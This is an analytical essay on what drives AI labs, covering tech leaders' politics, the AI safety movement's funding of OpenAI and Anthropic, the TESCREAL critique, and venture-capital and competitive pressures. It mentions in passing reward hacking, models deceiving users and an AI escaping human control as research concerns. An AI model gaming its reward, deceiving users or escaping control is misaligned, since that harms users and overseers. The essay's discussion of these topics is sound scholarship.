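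The swing to the right was much less evident further down the industry. About 80 per cent of donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in the same election cycle, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025). Nicholas Riccardi reported in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (2025) that almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters opposed Trump.

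The swing at the top does not necessarily mean that anyone's beliefs changed. Founders in 2017 already disliked regulation, but the Democrats mostly left their industry alone, so voting for them had few drawbacks. Once a Democratic administration began to regulate cryptocurrency and AI, the same beliefs gave founders a reason to turn away from the party. Sam Altman gave a six-figure sum to Joe Biden's joint campaign fund for the 2024 election, according to Fortune (2024), and by July 2025 he was calling himself "politically homeless", as Ashley Lutz reported in *Sam Altman slams Democratic Party, declares himself ‘politically homeless’* (2025). Party allegiance is therefore a poor guide to whether the underlying outlook has lasted.

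Self-interest explains the swing at least as well. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times (2025) pointed out that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders both backed Trump, had more than 150 cryptocurrency-related companies in its portfolio. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Tech for Trump*, one of those founders, Ben Horowitz, also objected to a Democratic proposal to tax unrealised capital gains (the rise in value of shares that their owner has not yet sold). His objection casts some doubt on the survey's most surprising result. The researchers asked about taxes on people "making" over a certain amount a year, which most people would take to mean income. Founders' fortunes are mostly in shares, so many could support such a tax without expecting to pay much.

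### The people who write the code

Technology bosses and their staff already differed politically before 2024. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech*, the political scientist Niels Selling described his research with Pontus Strimling on the politics of American technology workers. Only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal than technology workers, and no other sector's employees were as hostile to established authority. Technology leaders were less conservative than leaders elsewhere, yet the gap between leaders and employees was the fourth largest among the eighteen sectors. Selling and Strimling found that the unusual politics were linked to the profession rather than to technology firms, so an accountant at a software company would not necessarily share them.

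European data show a similar division. In *The high-tech elite* (2025), Gilad Be’ery and Dmitry Epstein used the European Social Survey, in which representative samples from many countries answer the same questions about values. They applied the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges values along two lines. One sets openness to change against conservation, meaning attachment to tradition and security. The other sets concern for others against concern for one's own success. Software developers were more individualistic and less attached to tradition than other professionals and managers. Other technology workers, such as support staff, had much the same values as those professionals and managers.

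*The High-Tech Elite*, an earlier version of the work that Be'ery and Epstein presented at a conference in 2023, reports that technology workers cared more than the general population about the welfare of people in general and less about that of the people close to them. In other well-paid occupations, the two kinds of concern rose or fell together. Someone with the technology workers' values might accept a good deal of trouble for colleagues and neighbours in return for a benefit to humanity, which is a common way of justifying work on powerful AI. However, the differences shrank when the researchers controlled for age, sex, education and income, so some of the apparent outlook of the occupation is due to its workers being disproportionately young, male and educated.

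Both studies look at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether people in technology brought their outlook with them or acquired it in the field. *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve*, by Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, sets out to distinguish the two by following the same Germans from before university into their careers.

### What the richest say in public

The evidence on the most powerful people in the industry comes mainly from what they publish. Brockmann and colleagues found official English-language Twitter accounts for 30 of the 100 richest people in technology. They collected 49,790 tweets from them and the same number from a random sample of American users, then counted words on particular subjects.

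The billionaires used words related to merit in 4,633 tweets and the ordinary users in 2,267. The researchers took this as evidence that the technology elite believes in meritocracy, the idea that rewards should go to the able and hard-working. But their list of merit words included "value", "important" and any word beginning with "great", and "great" was one of the billionaires' favourite words. A tweet about a great product launch would have counted as being about merit. A standard list of words about achievement produced a similar two-to-one ratio, but people who run companies have more reason than most to tweet about achievements.

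The result on democracy is weaker. The billionaires mentioned it more often than ordinary users did, in 2.7 per cent of tweets against 1.4 per cent, but the word list included "conference" and "convention", events that technology executives often attend. The correlations between topics also don't support the researchers' inference that the elite denies the influence of money on democracy. In the billionaires' tweets, mentions of money correlated with mentions of power (0.21), and mentions of power with mentions of democracy (0.11), but mentions of money and democracy were almost unrelated. The researchers called this logically inconsistent, but when the first two correlations are that low, the third could lie anywhere from about −0.95 to 0.99. Even among ordinary users, the correlation between money and democracy was only 0.05.

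To allow for the influence of publicity staff, Brockmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with rich people outside technology, who can also afford such staff. They still found systematic differences, which makes it less likely that they were only measuring publicists' style, although a technology company's publicists do promote different products from a property developer's. In letters explaining their charitable gifts, the technology billionaires often promised to make the world better, but so did other very rich donors.

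### Fourteen texts by AI leaders

Only one of these text studies focuses on the people who run and finance AI labs. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), Héctor Pérez-Urbina began with 19 executives and investors and selected seven who had written at length about technology and society. He analysed two texts each by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Demis Hassabis had published nothing that met his criteria.

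By "techno-supremacy doctrine" he meant an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He read each text sentence by sentence and attached codes from two lists. One list had twelve codes for aspects of the doctrine, such as predicting a near-perfect future or treating technology as the main cause of progress, and each had an opposite code for sentences that contradicted it. The other had ten codes for ways of responding to worries about AI, from admitting a risk to dismissing it. Each code had a weight of 1 or 2. Adding up the weighted codes per 1,000 words gave a total in favour of the doctrine, *P*, and a total against it, *A*, from which he calculated two scores:

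$$\text{Adherence} = P - A \qquad\qquad \text{Balance} = \frac{\min(P, A)}{P + A}$$

In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). That is three and two per 1,000 words, respectively, which contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If the text's responses to worries about AI add 2 points, *P* is 10. If the points against the doctrine total 5, adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and balance is 5 / 15, or about 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is completely one-sided, and 0.5 means it is evenly divided.

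The average text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the texts varied widely. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and Altman's *The Intelligence Age* were strongly in favour. Amodei's remarks to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, about Anthropic's policy for limiting the risks of its models, were strongly against, and Suleyman's 2024 article on containing AI also leaned against. On this evidence, industry leaders do not share one outlook, at least in public, but they did argue in a similar way. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author admitted some risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical remedy. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, in which he admitted no risks.

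The scoring may make this habit look worse than it is. Admitting a risk earns one point against the doctrine, while proposing a technical remedy earns two points in favour. An executive who warns that models may deceive their users, and then calls for research on detecting deception, is therefore scored as an adherent. Yet technical research may be the sensible response to a problem inside the software. The codes also depend on one researcher's judgement of what counts as excessive trust.

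Pérez-Urbina reported that adherence to the doctrine rose after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and that the authors' views moved further apart. He noted that most of the texts with the strongest signs of the doctrine were written after the launch. But so were ten of the 14 texts in the study, so one would expect three or four of any top five to be recent by chance. Only Pichai and Khosla had one text from before the launch and one from after it. Both became much more favourable to the doctrine, Pichai between a 2020 article supporting AI regulation and a 2025 piece on a "golden age of innovation". Two authors are too few to establish a trend across the industry.

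The occasion for each text also affects its content. Amodei's two texts came out within a year of each other, but the first was a speech about safety policy and the second was a long essay on the good that AI could do, so the second naturally contained more hopeful predictions. Pérez-Urbina himself warned against reading such differences as changes of conviction.

### From words to decisions

He also urged readers to compare what AI leaders write with how their companies design products, lobby and spend money. One case from his own material shows how far words and actions can diverge. In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Of the 19 executives and investors on his original list, only Musk signed it, and Musk started xAI the same year. Musk may have been sincere about the danger and decided that a rival lab was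 the best alternative to a pause, or the pause may have appealed to him because he did not yet have a model of his own.

Opposition to regulation raises the same problem on a larger scale, because an AI executive who believes in free markets and one who only wants to protect profits will both lobby against a strict safety law. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to study decisions in which belief and interest conflict. For example, a lab's leaders might distrust regulators but have to decide whether to support a law that would benefit the lab by burdening its smaller rivals.

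Some of Altman's and Amodei's texts are among the furthest apart in Pérez-Urbina's study, yet both men run companies that raise billions of dollars to train ever more capable models. Their differences of outlook therefore cannot explain why both companies keep building these models, though they may still affect how much testing a model gets or which customers a company refuses.

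## The case that the AI safety movement shaped the labs

In the early 2000s, hardly anyone outside a few web forums and one small institute worried much that AI might wipe out humanity. Within twenty years, people from that circle had financed, advised or founded several of the companies that build the most capable models. The AI safety movement that grew out of that circle is far smaller than the technology elite. Its members may disagree about markets or government, but they share a specific belief about the dangers of AI.

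Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traced concern about AI safety to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. Organised work began around 2000, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, many prominent researchers credit his essays and his Harry Potter fan fiction with drawing them into the field. The movement later gained money and recruits from effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some effective altruists rank AI among the greatest risks because they think even a small cut in the chance of human extinction would do more good than a great deal of ordinary charity.

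### How the network recruits and persuades

The fullest study of this network is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. They called it an epistemic community, meaning a network of people who share methods, standards of evidence and aims, and who advise on policy or practice. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes their method as an ethnography of forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. The abstract for a talk by Ahmed, published by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, lists four ways the community grows and produces knowledge: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

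*From Paperclips to Bombs* describes a hypothetical computer science student, worried about ethics, who joins a campus group, reads the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student takes a job building language models and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. The forums also influence whose ideas get attention. On LessWrong, the best known, moderators review every newcomer's first contribution, and members vote posts up or down, according to the paper.

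Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities estimate when the danger will arrive, which gives readers some reason to change career now. Research papers turn the danger into problems that engineers can work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, give the example of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author was Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. Prize competitions offer money for work on questions the sponsors choose, so they can attract people who have never visited the forums.

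Ahmed told Justin Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the team began in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was giving large sums of money to the field. Some computer science professors used his grants to buy themselves out of teaching and did not look into the ideas behind the money. FTX collapsed that November, but the community kept growing.

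An ethnography of this kind can show how ideas and recruits reach the labs, but not how often they changed a manager's decisions. The money is easier to trace because grants and share sales leave records.

### The money behind three labs

DeepMind's early funding is the hardest to check. In the usual account, the investor Peter Thiel was an early backer, and DeepMind's founders met him through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. This account rests on journalism and participants' memories. The philosopher Émile P. Torres told Hendrix that Yudkowsky played "an integral role" in DeepMind's founding and funding. Sam Altman wrote much the same on Twitter in 2023, but he never worked at DeepMind and may have enjoyed the irony of crediting Yudkowsky, a critic of AI companies, with helping to start one.

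The link to OpenAI is far better documented. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years (*OpenAI General Support*, 2017). The foundation is close to effective altruism and is funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee the lab's safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend.

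OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and the foundation replied with this broader proposal. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and relatively little from the money. It reasoned that if powerful AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have much more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Later that year, the foundation granted MIRI, the movement's oldest institute, $3.75 million, also over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017). That was one-eighth of its grant to OpenAI, a company building AI.

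On the same page, the foundation disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It also said that its view of which labs mattered most came largely from its technical advisers. So when the movement gained a seat at OpenAI, OpenAI researchers were also influencing the movement by helping its largest funder decide which labs were important.

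People dispute whether the board seat changed anything. In the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a commenter who had gone through the messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky wrote that Karnofsky kept pressing the leadership to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter was sure that OpenAI would have started without the grant. That is certainly right, because OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant, but the money could still have affected how far it got.

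Another commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. The chance of at least one breakthrough in *n* draws is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

A lab with $100 million therefore has a 63 per cent chance of success, and another $30 million raises it to 73 per cent. A lab with $1 billion is almost certain to succeed with or without the extra $30 million. OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the company said in 2024 that its non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Open Philanthropy's grant was probably about a fifth of the total. The odds in the model are invented, but the grant looks more important when compared with the donations OpenAI received than with the pledges its founders announced.

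Anthropic's first investors were even closer to the movement. The company raised $124 million in May 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety, led the round, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Moskovitz also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had no ties to the movement. Anthropic announced that Bankman-Fried led the next round and that two of his colleagues took part. The round raised $580 million, according to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site.

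The movement's donors supplied much of Anthropic's money when it had no product and about 40 staff. However, its founders had worked on AI safety before any of these donors bought shares, so the donors probably backed priorities that already existed. Their money may have given Anthropic time to pursue those priorities before it needed ordinary venture capital. Anthropic later broke with parts of the movement, in 2026.

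### Safety on the agenda

Members of the movement say it made the labs take catastrophic risk seriously when nobody else would. They have a good case about the early years. Until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", as the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer, and government funding agencies showed little interest. A young researcher who wanted to study how a future AI system might escape human control had few places to work. Donors paid for research posts, and sympathetic people inside DeepMind and OpenAI let researchers pursue the subject before the labs had products to protect or regulators to satisfy.

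The best evidence that this influence lasted may be the harms that labs now plan for. Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would make them add safeguards or hold a model back. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, notes that these mostly cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control. Most contain no trigger for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's cover discriminatory harm. This selection looks much more like the movement's ranking of risks than a response to the harms that researchers had documented best, which would have included discrimination.

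But governments also fear new weapons, and once one lab had published a framework, others could copy it. Putting a risk on the agenda also does not make it a priority. A lab could have a safety team because of the movement, and its managers could still overrule that team whenever a launch is at stake.

Silva also counted papers at ten leading AI conferences and found that safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, overtaking research on AI ethics. Silva considers this a loss, because only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. The growth coincided with the spread of ChatGPT, which gave many people outside the movement a reason to study the safety of language models.

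### The "TESCREAL" argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres give the movement a larger and less flattering role. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argued that a family of related ideologies drives the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. The acronym covers:

- transhumanism, the use of technology to overcome the limits of human biology
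- extropianism, an early and strongly optimistic form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, the expectation that superhuman AI will transform history
- cosmism, a vision of spreading through space and remaking it
- rationalism, the project of better reasoning associated with LessWrong
- effective altruism
- longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Torres, who spent ten years in these circles, told Hendrix that the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft invested billions in AI labs, but not why anyone founded the labs when AGI was far from being a product. Torres says that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, already had a history in the movement and had taken from it the idea that superhuman AI would be the turning point of human history, leading to either utopia or extinction. Effective altruism and transhumanism then influenced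 OpenAI and Anthropic. On this account, people who fear AI and people who long for it share the same basic belief, and even the most frightened want AGI eventually.

Gebru and Torres also trace these ideologies to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps companies avoid accountability for present harm. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly, because nobody can write a safety test for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

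The claim about founders' motives is the stronger part of the argument. It fits the dates, and it does not require most employees to believe these ideas. Torres accepts that many people at the labs reject them or have never heard of them.

The genealogy is more doubtful. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh defended a left-wing tradition of transhumanism that the acronym obscures. Torres replies that left-wing transhumanists exist but have contributed little to the movement behind AGI. That may be true, but it makes the bundle harder to test, because anyone who doesn't fit can be left out.

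An idea's origins are also poor evidence of its current effects. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, yet a researcher who calculates a correlation is not practising eugenics. Gebru and Torres would need separate evidence that eugenic attitudes affect decisions at the labs today.

The ambition to build general machine intelligence also predates most of the bundle. The researchers who founded the field at Dartmouth College in 1956 hoped to make machines simulate every aspect of intelligence. Globaia, in a summary of the paper, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. Torres's suggestion that without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now" therefore overstates their influence. The ideologies may well have revived the goal in the 2000s, when most AI researchers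 preferred narrower problems. Meta and DeepSeek now pursue it too, with much weaker ties to the movement, so rivalry and the hope of profit seem able to sustain the race whatever started it.

### Did the worry speed up the race?

Some critics, including some inside the AI safety movement, think its main effect was to make AI arrive sooner. Their argument requires only that some people wanted to build AI because the movement warned that it would be the most powerful technology ever built. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found OpenAI.

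The movement also supplied researchers whose work made AI more capable. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic listed its team's earlier research. The list included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but also GPT-3, an early large language model, and scaling laws, which describe how predictably models improve as they grow. It also included learning from human preferences, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success set off a rush of investment.

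Endorsement may have mattered as well as staff. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI's real benefit from the Open Philanthropy grant was the movement's approval. A talented graduate who feared AI might be less hesitant to join a company building it if the best-known safety funder had a seat on its board. Karnofsky, who held that seat, left in 2021, before the directors briefly removed Altman in November 2023.

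The usual defence is that somebody would have built these systems anyway, so it was better for careful people to be among the builders. Google had money, chips and the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If Google would have released something like ChatGPT a few months later, the movement sped up progress only slightly and gained some influence over how labs handle risk. It sped up progress much more if Google would have kept its models in the laboratory for years, and there is no way to find out which would have happened. Karnofsky himself has accepted that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare.

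The defence is also convenient for anyone who wants to start a lab. Transformer describes how executives warn that AI could be catastrophic and then conclude that they must build it before somebody less careful does. A sincere founder or a cynical one could make this argument. Each new careful lab also adds to the competition the others face.

### A close-knit field

If the movement did influence the labs' ideas about risk, the labs may have inherited its blind spots. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), found that funders, researchers and lab staff in the field often work in the same buildings, live together and date one another. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers who think the field has misjudged a risk may have to disagree with their friends, landlords and future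 employers.

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research, using 6,442 papers on the two subjects from twelve conferences. In their network of authors, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and a small number of people accounted for most of the links between the camps. But 51 per cent of these authors had published work that mixed the two subjects, which suggests that the communities were not closed to each other. The study also left out papers that had appeared only online, as much of the safety movement's work does.

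*What holds AI safety together?*, in which social science doctoral students analysed 200 papers, describes a more open field. More than 95 per cent of the papers' authors belonged to one connected network with universities at its centre, while Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated less with outsiders. But the students picked the papers by hand, partly from the movement's own reading lists, and some fellows of non-profit programmes may have listed their university as their employer.

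Well-connected researchers' results can still go unchecked. In a pilot study, Navaie found that none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample was very small, and Navaie coded the papers alone, with no comparison group from other AI research.

Researchers in the movement reply that the ordinary academic route is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the leading edge of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". By then the lab may have replaced the model. A safety finding can only affect a release if it comes first, so for this purpose a quick, imperfect result may be more useful than a careful, slower one.

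Speed is a weaker excuse for the choice of research topics, because these can last for years. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (working out what the internal parts of a model do) "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Other researchers value the work more highly. But if Hendrycks is right about the source of that interest, a lab that the movement helped to finance was by then setting part of the movement's research agenda.

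## The case that investors and competition decide

Donors who worried about AI could pay for a lab's first years, but not for the computing it needed later. By early 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had put more than $20 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the US Federal Trade Commission. Few investors have that much money, and nearly all of them expect a return.

On the structural view, it therefore matters little who founds a lab. Suppose a founder wants to test every model for a year before releasing it. Customers move to a rival with a newer model, revenue falls short, and the next investors offer worse terms or refuse to invest. Without their money, the lab can't buy chips for its next model, and its best researchers leave for labs that can. The founder has to give up either the year of testing or the lab's place at the frontier, and either way the labs still at the frontier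 a few years later will be those that released quickly. The argument applies even if founders aren't greedy and never change their minds, because competition removes the labs that behave differently.

Legal protections may not keep a lab to its mission. A chapter of the Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) predicts "amoral drift" towards profit at OpenAI and Anthropic, although both companies limited their shareholders' power. It attributes the drift to "superstakeholders", meaning other parties with large stakes in the companies' future profits. For example, an engineer who owns valuable shares has a reason to want fast growth even if no outside shareholder can dismiss the board.

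### Why venture capital rewards fast growth

Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies and profit if those stakes rise in value. Suppose a fund invests $5 million in each of 20 start-ups and aims to turn its $100 million into $300 million. Twelve fail and return nothing. Seven return only what the fund invested in them, a total of $35 million. The last one must return $265 million, or 53 times the fund's investment in it.

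Even if all twelve failures had returned their cost, giving the fund another $60 million, the last company would still need to return $205 million, or 41 times its cost. The fund's managers therefore have good reason to prefer plans that might produce an enormous success.

Founders may see the same plans differently. In a simple example, each start-up can choose between a safe plan, which is certain to double the fund's $5 million, and a gamble, which has a one-in-ten chance of returning $150 million and otherwise returns nothing. If all 20 choose the safe plan, the fund gets $200 million and misses its target. If all 20 gamble, and their outcomes are independent, the fund has about a 61 per cent chance of reaching $300 million. But each founder has only one company, and the gamble gives it a 90 per cent chance of failing.

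Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, built a theory on this difference. They argued that venture capitalists often have to persuade cautious founders to take more risk, whereas the standard account had been that investors watch founders closely to stop them from slacking or wasting money. In return for taking more risk, founders can sell some of their shares early, keep their jobs in bad times and find a soft landing if the company fails. A founder who accepts this bargain may hire people without vetting them, launch unfinished products and neglect legal compliance. Customers and the public bear part of the risk, although they had no say in the bargain.

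The contracts add to the pressure. Venture capitalists usually hold preferred shares, which means they get their money back before the founders receive anything. If the company sells for no more than the investors put in, the founders get nothing, so a disappointing sale may be worth no more to them than a complete failure. Investors also typically provide only enough money for 12 to 24 months and have no duty to invest again, so a founder who wants to grow slowly has to persuade investors to fund that plan every year or two.

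However, Broughman and Wansley also cite evidence that founders have gained power. In 2002, venture capitalists controlled 37.3 per cent of start-up boards after the first large funding round, but by 2017 the figure was 10.1 per cent. Investors who have already persuaded a founder to take risks may not need control of the board. But a founder willing to disappoint investors can do so more easily now than twenty years ago, which is hard to reconcile with the structural view.

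### When a technology company pays

The venture capital arithmetic fits a lab's earliest investors best. Anthropic would have to be worth about $69 trillion, more than twice what the US economy produces in a year, for someone who bought shares when it listed at $1.3 trillion to make 53 times their money. Late investors have to accept a far smaller multiple, but they still lose money if the company grows less than expected.

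Unlike a venture fund, Microsoft, Amazon and Google do not need one or two successful investments to make up for losses on the rest, and they can gain from a lab in other ways. A lab that rents its investor's servers returns part of the investment as revenue, and the FTC found in its staff report that the partnerships gave the three companies access to sensitive technical and business information. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, warned that such deals could also lock labs in. These investors are therefore more likely to influence whose chips a lab uses and where it sells its models than to push it towards a 53-fold return. They can probably be more patient than a venture fund, but all three also develop their own AI models, so they may care less whether the lab survives.

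Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are a useful comparison because their parent companies fund them, so only the part of the structural view about competition applies to them directly. If they release models as hastily as the labs that have to raise money, competition probably matters more than investors' terms.

### A start-up that changed with each funding round

Some of the closest evidence on investors' influence comes from a company that did not build AI models. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky spent 19 months in 2012 and 2013 at a San Francisco start-up he called AllDone, first as an unpaid intern and later as an operations manager. The company matched customers with plumbers, tutors and other local workers. He described it in his dissertation, *Working Algorithms* (2018), and in a book, *Behind the Startup* (2024).

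After AllDone's first round of venture capital, its executives wanted to attract more users quickly. Engineers could not automate everything in time, so some 200 contractors in the Philippines did by hand work that users might have assumed was automated. The executives then needed revenue to attract a second round. They replaced the flat monthly fee for sellers with a charge for each contact with a potential customer, so some sellers might pay ten times as much, according to Penn Today's *‘Behind the Startup’ looks at venture capital and inequality*. Ten low-paid support agents in the Las Vegas area had to explain the change by phone, and abuse from callers made all ten cry. Revenue rose, and AllDone soon raised its second round.

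The new investors expected a more orderly company, so the executives hired managers and introduced formal procedures. According to Nathan Schneider's review of *Behind the Startup*, AllDone later closed its Las Vegas operation and moved the work to a call centre in Utah. Schneider also describes how support workers secretly gave investors who tried the platform more personal service than other users received, and passed this off as the software working normally. The investors' expectations therefore affected what AllDone did and what it let them see.

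All the full-time staff in San Francisco had some equity, so they could gain from the company's growth, but very few of the contractors had any. In an interview with Elena van Stee about the book, Shestakofsky said he wanted to explain how financing leads technology founders to behave as they do, whereas popular accounts often portray them as villains or fools.

AllDone's priorities changed as its need for funding changed, which supports Shestakofsky's explanation. But most start-ups need revenue eventually, and he had no similar company without venture capital to compare it with. AllDone was also unusually successful, reaching a valuation of more than $3 billion, so the study cannot show what happens to firms that resist their investors. In a Q&A for his publisher, UC Press, he extended the argument to generative AI. His fieldwork ended nine years before the launch of ChatGPT, so this is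 an inference from an older kind of company.

### Why companies in one field grow alike

Companies can also become alike without any investor telling them to. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called this process institutional isomorphism in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983, reprinted in 2000) and identified three pressures behind it.

- Coercive pressure comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. An AI example is the labs' accord with the US administration on outside safety audits.
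- Mimetic pressure arises from uncertainty, when organisations copy whoever seems to be succeeding. After ChatGPT became popular, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all launched chatbots, although it was unclear whether a chatbot could make a profit.
- Normative pressure comes from shared training and professional networks. AI labs hire from the same doctoral programmes and from one another, so a researcher who moves from Google to Anthropic probably arrives with similar ideas of what counts as a good result.

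DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to grow more alike when they depended on a few suppliers, had vague goals and worked with poorly understood technology. AI labs meet all three conditions. They get their chips from a handful of companies, several labs aim to "benefit humanity", and their engineers cannot fully predict what the next model will be able to do.

Their theory differs from a purely economic one because it allows for copying that brings no practical benefit. Rivals may launch chatbots out of ordinary competition, because customers want them, just as media companies followed Netflix into streaming, an example in Omnia's *The Social Structures That Shape AI*. A clearer sign of isomorphism would be a practice that companies adopted mainly to look respectable, despite doubting its value.

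### Hype for outsiders, rigour inside

For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young American AI companies. The entrepreneurs often held their work to scientific standards. They chose data carefully and checked that their systems worked, and one had outside academics test the company's models. But many investors and customers could not judge such work or had little interest in it. Two entrepreneurs recalled investors dismissing their presentations as "science projects" or "high school projects".

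Thirteen of the 23 described "AI" as a label that appealed to people with money but had no precise technical meaning. They resented rivals who used it with little technology behind it, but admitted doing the same. Accuracy figures could also mislead. One entrepreneur knew that outsiders wanted to see accuracy of at least 90 per cent. If a model fell short when the right answer had to be among its top three guesses, the company could count the top five instead, which raised the score without improving the model. Another entrepreneur's company used varied, realistic data, and its results looked worse than those of competitors with more uniform data.

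Sociologists call this decoupling, which means that a company meets outsiders' expectations in public while its daily work follows other standards. It is a problem for the structural view, because the pressure often changed what entrepreneurs said more than how they worked. But the pressure sometimes changed the product as well. One company gave up medical AI that an entrepreneur there thought could save lives, partly because regulatory approval was so expensive. It turned to something she considered more profitable but less useful.

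The entrepreneurs may have described themselves too favourably in the interviews, since it is more comfortable to present oneself as a careful scientist under pressure than as someone who exaggerates out of enthusiasm. Winecoff and Watkins also noticed that few of them could give a concrete example of a benefit from the AI label. Many may therefore have been conforming to a common belief about investors rather than to anything an investor had asked for, much as DiMaggio and Powell would expect.

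Several entrepreneurs resisted by avoiding venture capital and raising money online from many small investors, who had little control over the company. Another said investors were so keen on AI that "they find you". Leading labs may have similar bargaining power during a boom, when investors compete to finance them. But crowdfunding could not pay for a frontier model, so a lab that turns down one large investor usually has to find another.

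A company can depend on others for data as well as money. *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development* (2018), by Rodney Sappington and a co-author, describes the medical AI start-up where Sappington was a senior data scientist in 2014 and 2015. It reports "intense VC oversight and intervention", and also describes an insurance company that offered the start-up data and money and wanted software to reduce unnecessary audits of doctors. When Sappington asked whether the same software could be used to find more doctors to audit, he felt his chief executive shift in his chair, because the start-up needed the data. This is one participant's memory of a meeting, but it shows how dependence on a partner can make a reasonable question about misuse unwelcome.

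### Industry and the norms of research

Universities depend on industry too. They can seldom afford the computing needed for leading models, and about 70 per cent of people with new AI doctorates go straight into industry, according to research cited in *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025). Houssard examined a sample of just over 9,000 papers with published code to see whether academics had adopted companies' research habits. About 80 per cent came from purely academic teams, 15 per cent from mixed teams and 5 per cent from companies alone.

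The academic teams still covered a wider range of topics, and 23.2 per cent of their papers went on to full publication, compared with 4.7 per cent of those from companies. Company researchers put more effort into documenting their code and making it easy to use. Mixed teams chose topics similar to those of company teams, and 14.3 per cent of their papers reached full publication. So industry's influence seems strongest where academics work directly with company researchers.

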